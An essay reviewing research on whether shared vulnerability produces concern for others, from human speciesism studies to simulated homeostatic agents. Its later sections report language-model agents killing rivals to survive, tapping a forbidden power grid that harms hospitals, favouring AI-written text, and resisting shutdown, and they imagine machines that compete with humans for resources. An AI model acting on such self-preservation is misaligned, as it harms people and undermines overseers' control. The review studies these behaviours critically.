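People might favour humans because they think humans have richer minds or suffer more. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking people to imagine humans and chimpanzees with equal minds.

In one experiment, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans. The researchers told them that mental capacities varied within each species, that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could feel pain equally. Participants then chose which of two patients with a lethal disease should get the only dose of medicine.

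When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, 77% or 78% of participants favoured the human, depending on the level of those capacities. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, 66% still favoured the human and only 14% the chimpanzee. A second experiment included chimpanzees with human-level or greater intelligence. When the chimpanzee was the more intelligent patient, 53% favoured the human and 29% the chimpanzee.

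This comes close to directly testing whether shared vulnerability is enough. Both patients had the same disease, could feel the same pain and would die without the medicine, yet most participants put the human first. Philosophers use the term speciesism for giving a being more or less moral weight just because of its species.

Participants may not have fully accepted the story. In the first experiment, 41 people rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than the humans' even after reading that the two were equal. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis, but including them didn't change the pattern. Participants may also have imagined the human patient's family waiting for news, which they could do even if they believed the minds were equal.

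In later studies, many participants thought that members of any species should put their own kind first. This view looks more like loyalty than a belief that humans are superior, though some participants seemed to hold that belief too.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes an experiment in which the animals could suffer and the humans couldn't. Some participants judged whether it was right to kill ten puppies to save 100 others. Other participants judged the same trade-off for human patients who were still alive but had permanently lost the ability to feel pleasure or pain. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), killing the patients averaged 3.1 and killing the puppies 3.8. Participants may have been thinking of who the patients used to be, or of their relatives. Concern for the patients' own suffering can't explain the lower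 rating, because the patients could no longer suffer.

The preference for humans is even clearer when saving members of one species means killing members of the other. In another study that Kahane and Caviola describe, 84% of participants thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 humans, but only 4% thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs.

All of these choices were hypothetical, but the researchers also ran an experiment with real money. They told 208 students at Oxford about a plan for painful medical experiments on either 50 human infants or 50 young pigs. The experiments would lead to a medicine for thousands of others of the same species. The students could give part of their £3 payment to a group trying to stop the research. They gave an average of 52p when the subjects were infants and 21p when they were pigs.

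### Children on a sinking boat

Young children favour humans much less than adults do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats. They could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide. The table shows their choices when each boat held a single passenger.

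| Passengers | Children: saved human | Children: saved animal | Adults: saved human | Adults: saved animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human and a dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| A human and a pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |

When choosing between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the human. Wilks and colleagues overstate the adult result in their abstract, where they write that "almost all" adults saved the human.

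Picking the boat with more passengers can't explain the choices in the table, though some children may have done this. The results also held when the researchers removed children who had saved ten plates instead of a person.

Children and adults had similar views of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so the children's choices didn't simply reflect a higher opinion of animals' minds. In both age groups, people who saw a larger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more. The gap they saw in the capacity to suffer didn't reliably predict their choices, though it should have if people cared about animals because they recognized a shared vulnerability to pain.

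In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues repeated the comparison with monkeys, testing adults and children in the United States and Spain. They told participants a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain equally and survive on their own. The researchers scored saving the human as −1, saving the monkey as 1, and indecision as 0. When the human and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and children −0.14. The Spanish averages were similar, at −0.60 and −0.18.

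Children might have favoured monkeys because they saw them as more helpless, but the experiments give this idea little support, since neither children nor adults clearly preferred the less capable of two monkeys. Children and adults in Spain did not clearly differ when choosing between one human and five monkeys. Children may also be more inclined than adults to treat any two options equally.

Wilks and colleagues suspect that people learn to rank humans far above other animals during adolescence, as they find out how society uses animals. They found no clear change between the ages of 5 and 9, which fits a later shift, but they didn't test any teenagers. Experience of need is unlikely to explain the difference between children and adults. Most adults have been ill, hurt and hungry more often than a seven-year-old has, so if such experience widened concern, adults should be more willing than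 children to save the dogs.

### The meat paradox

Many people who eat meat dislike the idea of hurting animals. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can resolve it by giving up meat, but it is easier to decide that the animals don't have much of a mind.

In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated two 2012 studies by Bastian and colleagues to test whether people deny mental capacities to animals used for food. They showed 959 American meat-eaters pictures of a cow and a lamb. They said one would move to another paddock and spend its time eating grass with others of its kind, and a slaughterhouse would kill the other and sell it as meat. Participants rated how much each animal had each of 15 mental capacities, including fear, pain and joy.

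On a scale from 1 to 7, the animal bound for slaughter received an average rating of 4.66, and the other animal received 4.81. The researchers varied which animal was bound for slaughter, so a general belief that cows are cleverer than lambs can't explain the difference.

The effect is small. The paper reports a d of 0.30, which is the difference in ratings divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. Divided by the spread of the ratings themselves, the difference is about 0.15. The description of an animal grazing in company may also have made people think about its pleasures, which would raise that animal's rating rather than lower the other's.

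Participants in this experiment only read about an animal's fate. *Animals Like Us* describes a study by Loughnan and colleagues in which eating meat reduced the moral standing people gave animals and, indirectly, their belief that the animals could feel pain. The word people use for an animal may also matter. According to *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, describing an animal as "food" makes people think it is less able to suffer. The paper also notes that meat marketing tends to avoid references to live animals.

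In the other study that Jacobs and colleagues repeated, people were less willing to eat the kinds of animals they thought had richer minds (r = −0.45 across 32 animals). But participants who saw more mind in animals in general were hardly less willing to eat them (r = −0.06). People can apparently eat animals without denying that they have minds.

Still, how much vulnerability people see in an animal depends partly on what they want from it. This makes the meat paradox a problem for the view that people would care about animals if they only noticed their vulnerability. Some of this bias goes against people's own standards. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, cite research in which people were more reluctant to credit animals with minds than they thought they should be.

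Moral arguments can also backfire. Kahane and Caviola cite evidence that meat-eaters who heard ethical arguments for vegetarianism endorsed speciesist beliefs more strongly than those who heard health arguments.

### Why people care about some animals

Many people care about animals. They pay for a cat's surgery, give up meat or campaign to save sharks. Kahane and Caviola report that when 140 people divided $100 between two equally effective charities, one for humans and one for animals, they gave the animal charity $32 on average.

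Shared needs don't explain this concern well. Dogs and pigs are similar in size, behaviour and intelligence, and both can suffer, but people treat them very differently. *Speciesism in everyday language* notes that people give dogs and cats special protection and sometimes consider them "like a person", while they usually see harm to food animals as permissible.

Childlike features may explain some of people's affection for pets. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* reports that such features make animals' faces look cuter to children and draw their gaze. This fits the theory that human concern grew out of care for the young. But Miralles and colleagues used only photographs of adult animals and still found large differences in how people responded to different species. People also eat lambs, even though lambs are among the most childlike animals.

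Contact with animals also seems to matter. In the first of Wilks's studies, children who regularly spent time with dogs leaned slightly towards saving dogs over humans, while other children leaned towards humans. The children who spent time with dogs also favoured humans over pigs less strongly. A smaller follow-up found no clear effect of contact. Hawkins and Williams surveyed more than 1,000 Scottish children for *Childhood Attachment to Pets* (2017) and found that those more attached to their pets had more positive attitudes to animals. But contact may not explain these differences, because families that like animals are more likely to get a dog. Nor does regular contact always stop people from harming animals, since pig farmers see pigs every day and still send them to slaughter.

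Contact and cuteness are unlikely to make many people care about an octopus. Ragusa argues that people often feel more compassion when they learn how intelligent octopuses are, how bees cooperate or how fish look after their young. Behaviour they recognise from human life seems to move them more than knowing that an octopus gets hungry.

Moral reasoning may extend concern further. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* cites studies in which vegetarians and members of animal protection groups had stronger empathic brain responses to animals than other people did. Their empathy may have come before their principles, so these studies don't show that the principles strengthened it. But in Miralles's survey, people's diet was related to which species they would save, and not clearly to which species they thought they understood. This suggests that moral views can affect concern separately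 from empathy.

Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, and they hold that equal harms matter equally whether a human or an animal suffers them. Someone who accepts this principle has good reason to care about a pig's pain because it resembles their own. This reasoning depends partly on shared vulnerability, but it also depends on the principle, which people don't come to accept simply by having needs.

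Laws also protect animals, though mostly only as far as human interests allow. Kahane and Caviola note that British rules on animal research weigh the harm to the animals against the benefits. Painful research on people without their consent would be unacceptable even if it promised large benefits.

Humans have more power than other animals, so they decide how much the animals' suffering counts. A football fan who attacks a rival risks revenge, and a herder who cheats his neighbour may need that neighbour's help next year, but a pig can't retaliate, bargain or vote, and people also want to eat it. In one survey that Kahane and Caviola describe, people with more speciesist views were also more likely to think that strong groups should dominate weak ones (r = 0.42). If a machine became much more capable than people, it might decide how much human suffering counts in the same way.

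## Whether a vulnerable machine would care about humans

Every person with needs also has a childhood, a society and an evolved brain, so nobody can observe the effect of needs alone. In a simulation, researchers can give an agent a need without any of these. Yoshida and Man did this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), using a task based on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it.

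### One agent with food and one without

Each of the two simulated agents is either fed or hungry. At every step, a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. Only one of them, the possessor, can act, either by eating the food or by passing it to its partner. The possessor earns a reward whenever its drive falls, so it learns to keep its drive low.

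The researchers trained possessors under four conditions:

| Sees whether the partner is hungry | Partner's need added to its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely shared |
| Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| No | Yes | Shared often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Yes | Yes | Shared mainly when the partner was hungry |

They added the partner's need with this equation:

D = D possessor + w × D partner

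The weight w determines how much the partner's need counts, and the researchers set it at 0.5. A fed agent has a drive of 0.05 and a hungry one has a drive of 3.00. Suppose the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it stays fed. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of going hungry, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

| Expected drive after one step | Eat | Pass |
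|---|---|---|
| Possessor's own | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Partner's | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Total with no coupling (w = 0) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Total with w = 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Lower is better, so the uncoupled agent eats and the coupled one shares. The choice flips at a weight of about 0.1 because passing the food gives the possessor a 10% chance of the same hunger it relieves in its partner. If the possessor were hungry too, it would eat first unless the weight were above 1.

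This example covers only one step, while the trained agents learned to maximise reward over many. But Yoshida and Man also mapped every possible change of state and concluded that eating is always best for a possessor that has only its own needs. They say sharing requires some motivation beyond the agent's own homeostasis.

In their simulation, the designer supplies that motivation by choosing the weight. Since reward is the fall in drive, adding half the partner's drive to the possessor's own is mathematically the same as giving the possessor half of any reward the partner gets. The possessor's own needs don't make it share. If it had the same coupling but no needs of its own, it would have no reason to keep the food.

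The pair also tested agents that might later need each other. Two agents moved around a field, collecting food that they could eat or pass on. An agent that ran very low on energy couldn't move and would starve unless the other fed it, and occasional accidents could leave either one in this state. Again, only the coupled agents learned to share, although Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents which depend on one another should learn to keep each other alive.

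That doesn't refute the argument, which assumes agents that look far ahead. Each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps. In training, a reward lost 1% of its value for every step of delay, so a reward 2,000 steps away was worth almost nothing. More patient agents might have learned to look after a partner who could rescue them later.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a simpler agent that was easier to inspect. When coupled to its partner, the agent fetched food and carried it down a corridor to the partner. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or gave the agent a false reading of the partner's energy. Helping lowered the agent's final energy level from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

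When Sanyal made staying alive harder, the agent did not rescue its partner at any of the coupling strengths tested. Sanyal also points out that seeing the partner's need made no difference by itself because, without coupling, nothing about the partner could affect how the agent scored its options. A more complex agent might find some other reason to act on what it sees.

### Reading a partner's expression

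In these experiments, the possessor received its partner's energy level directly from the simulation. Animals have to work this out from faces, sounds and behaviour, so in 2025 Yoshida and Man gave their agents a simple kind of facial expression. A fixed formula turned each agent's energy level into five numbers that the other agent could see.

The possessor learned to infer its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner. In a task where the possessor had to carry food to its partner, coupled agents that learned this rule and could observe the partner kept both alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Similar agents with an untrained, random rule kept both alive for about 1,100 to 1,200 steps. Agents without coupling did so for fewer than 400, whether or not they had learned the rule.

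Of the simulation results, this one best supports the contributing reading. The possessor's experience of its own energy level helped it understand its partner, and once the two were coupled, that understanding made its help more effective.

But the method worked because the simulation used the same formula for both agents. The researchers justify this by saying that animals of one species express their feelings through similar mechanisms. If the partner had looked hungry in the way the possessor looked full, the possessor would have misread it. Sanyal's false readings ended the helping altogether, so such a mistake could matter a great deal.

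### When the partner is human

Suppose a household robot has a light that dims as its battery runs down. It could learn from its own case that a dim light means low power. This wouldn't help it tell whether its owner, who has gone quiet over dinner, is tired, angry or ill.

The robot could instead learn about people from human data, such as recordings of their faces and their reports of what they felt. Language models already learn a great deal about feelings from human writing. But a robot could learn this way without having needs of its own.

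The simulated agents had the same kind of energy and the same hunger scale, so adding their drives together made sense. For a robot and a human, even if the robot read its owner perfectly, the designer would have to decide how much battery charge is as important as a missed meal. That exchange rate would affect the robot's choices just as the weight does.

A machine might need electricity, spare parts or computing time. Losing any of these could stop it from working, but that may not be much like dying. If its software is backed up, an engineer can install it in a new body, whereas nobody can do this for a human. People feel less for animals more distantly related to them, and a robot isn't related to humans.

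A vulnerable machine would have much more in common with other machines than with people. A robot that understood others by comparing them with itself would understand robots of the same model best. So if sharing needs does lead to concern, a robot should come to care about other robots before it cares about people. It might even compete with people for electricity.

### Language models that need energy

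Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a simulated grid where they used up energy and died if they ran out. The agents could gather food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. The models behaved very differently:

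| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% |

All these agents had the same need, so the need can't explain why some killed and others shared. The exact rates are unreliable because every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each probably comes from only six trials.

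The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer when the situation was called a game. But calling a situation a game does not remove a need such as hunger. The models may have been continuing a story about survival, using patterns learned from human writing.

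Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave language models a chance to save themselves by harming people. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw from a shared battery, give power to one another or tap a grid that supplied 10 units at once. The researchers told the models that the grid powered human hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was forbidden because it harmed people.

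Some of the 11 models almost never tapped the grid. Others did so often, and several of them did so more when power was scarce. The four copies of Qwen-2.5-72B tapped it about 20 times per run, out of a possible 52, when power was plentiful and about 31 times when it was scarce. Scarcity doesn't reliably make people less generous, but here it clearly increased the harm some models did.

Need explains only part of this behaviour, because every agent in the runs with plenty of power started with enough to survive. Even the models that left the grid alone rarely gave power to one another. Fewer than half of these agents survived, though in the scarcest condition all four could have lived by sharing the battery equally.

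The researchers also gave two of the worst-behaved models a "guilt" variable, which rose when an agent tapped the grid. Once it was high enough, the agent was told that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. With this and a similar signal for satisfaction after helping, Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid on 15% of turns under scarcity, down from 69%. Some agents apologised or gave power away.

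The message had already included an instruction to make amends, although Mohammadi and Yavari present these acts as the agents' own discovery. The designers had also decided what the agents should feel guilty about. Simply putting moral instructions in the prompt worked about as well for Gemini under scarcity, but much less well for Qwen.

The language models in both experiments are old, and newer ones may behave differently. None of the models tested was vulnerable in the way a body is. The energy level was a number in text, and the model was unharmed when it reached zero.

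### Do AI systems favour one another?

If a vulnerable machine cared most about other machines, it could treat humans as an out-group. There is already some evidence that language models favour AI, though these models have no needs that other machines could share.

In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between products, papers or films using two descriptions, one by a person and one by a model. They chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human raters. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). There were only 13 human raters, so the human figures are rough.

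Laurito and colleagues describe this as a possible bias against humans, and it might well hurt a person who can't afford AI help with a job application. But it doesn't show that the models were loyal to other AI. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found no clear sign that models preferred their own writing to other models' writing. The difference was about 2 percentage points and could have been chance. The models seem to prefer a style of writing they share.

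In another experiment, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistants" and 11.8% when they were labeled human. Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

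The models treated members of a meaningless colour group much worse than they treated humans. A model in "Group Blue" went along with a wrong answer from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect humans from this kind of bias.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found something similar when agents divided points between two groups. The agents favoured their own group over another group of AI agents, but not over a group they believed was human. The bias could return when they weren't sure whether the others were human.

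Some models even treat AI worse than people. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent instead of a human. For sensitive requests unrelated to power, the odds rose by about 43%.

Whether a model favours humans can also depend on how researchers measure it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that models' stated trust in human experts and algorithms didn't match the trust they showed when given examples of how each performed.

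These results show that training can make a model favour AI in one situation and humans in another, without giving the model anything to lose. They don't show that AI systems generally side with one another.

### What self-preservation costs

A machine that needs to preserve itself has a reason not to help when helping is dangerous. In the food-sharing example, the possessor shares with a hungry partner only if the weight it gives its partner's need exceeds its own risk of going hungry. If passing the food carried a 60% risk instead of 10%, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 would eat the food itself. So making this agent more vulnerable could make it less helpful.

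Masumori and Ikegami saw a similar conflict when they told language models to fetch treasure. Almost all the models went for it when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that the instructions called deadly, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini showed the same drop, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead.

Sometimes we would want a machine to refuse to put itself in danger. A delivery robot that won't drive into a river saves its owner money. But a rescue robot that turned back from a fire to protect its battery would be much less useful than one with no concern for itself. Researchers have also seen some AI systems resist being shut down.

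The researchers think survival needs could still help align AI with human values. If machines had to earn resources from society, those that cooperated with people would do better, and the machines could adapt as society changed. This might work while people control the electricity and the repair shops. Once machines could supply and repair themselves, the same pressure might favour those that stopped spending resources on humans.

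*“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) examines the popular comparison between AI and psychopaths, both of which can pursue goals rationally without guilt or compassion. A survival drive wouldn't necessarily give a machine either feeling, but it would give it something of its own to gain by hurting people, as psychopaths have.

Nerantzi argues that an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to harm someone. If this means physical pain, the patients who have never felt any make the claim doubtful, though they have suffered in other ways. Even if the machine did need to suffer to understand harm, it wouldn't follow that it should also fight for its own survival.

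### Coupling a machine directly to people

Designers who want a machine to respond to human needs could couple it directly to those needs and leave out the survival drive. In the equation, this means dropping the possessor's drive and keeping the partner's. The machine would still need to keep itself working, but it could charge its battery because a flat battery would stop it from helping.

This would remove the conflict between the machine's survival and its owner's, but the designers would still have to decide what counts as a need. Human wellbeing involves more than staying near a set point. A woman running a marathon is hot, thirsty and in pain, but she would be annoyed if a robot carried her off the course. The simulated agents that couldn't see their partner's state gave it more food than it needed, and a robot coupled only to hunger might do the same to its owner.

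The machine would also have to estimate its owner's state from what she says and does, so it might lower its drive by quieting her without helping her, like the father who shouts at his crying son. The simulated possessors couldn't do this, because their partner's expression changed only when its energy did.

Someone would also have to choose which people the robot is coupled to. A robot coupled only to its owner might take a neighbour's medicine to help its owner. Designers could give everyone the same weight, which would avoid the partiality that football fans show, but then the robot might leave its owner to help someone in greater need. A coupling can also fail, and Sanyal's agent stopped helping as soon as the link was gone.

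None of these problems is unique to coupling. Anyone who tells a machine to look after people has to specify which people and what looking after them involves, and giving the machine a survival drive doesn't determine either one.

### Empathy from a machine with no needs

Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can already do some of what people want from empathy. They cite a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' online questions and rated ChatGPT's bedside manner as better. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT expressed sympathy as readily for strangers as for anyone else, did not express less of it over time, and treated different groups equally. It also declined to unfairly favour someone it had expressed sympathy for.

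Some studies examine only how an AI's words affect people, without settling whether it feels anything. For the people it talks to, the AI's lack of needs may be an advantage. A nurse at the end of a night shift has to look after herself as well as her patients, but a chatbot can answer the hundredth frightened message as patiently as the first. If engineers gave it something like exhaustion, it might become less reliable.

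However, a machine without needs can still be biased. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 language models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned to predict text favoured the in-group and disparaged the out-group, as did some that had further training. So ChatGPT's even-handedness probably comes more from its training than from its lack of a body.

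The four also warn that constant sympathy could make people less patient with human friends, encourage selfish behaviour or leave them open to manipulation. Kind words are also only part of care, since a chatbot may comfort a man whose heating has broken down without doing anything to get it fixed. To find out whether it would put his interests first, researchers would have to test whether it helped him when doing so conflicted with its other goals.
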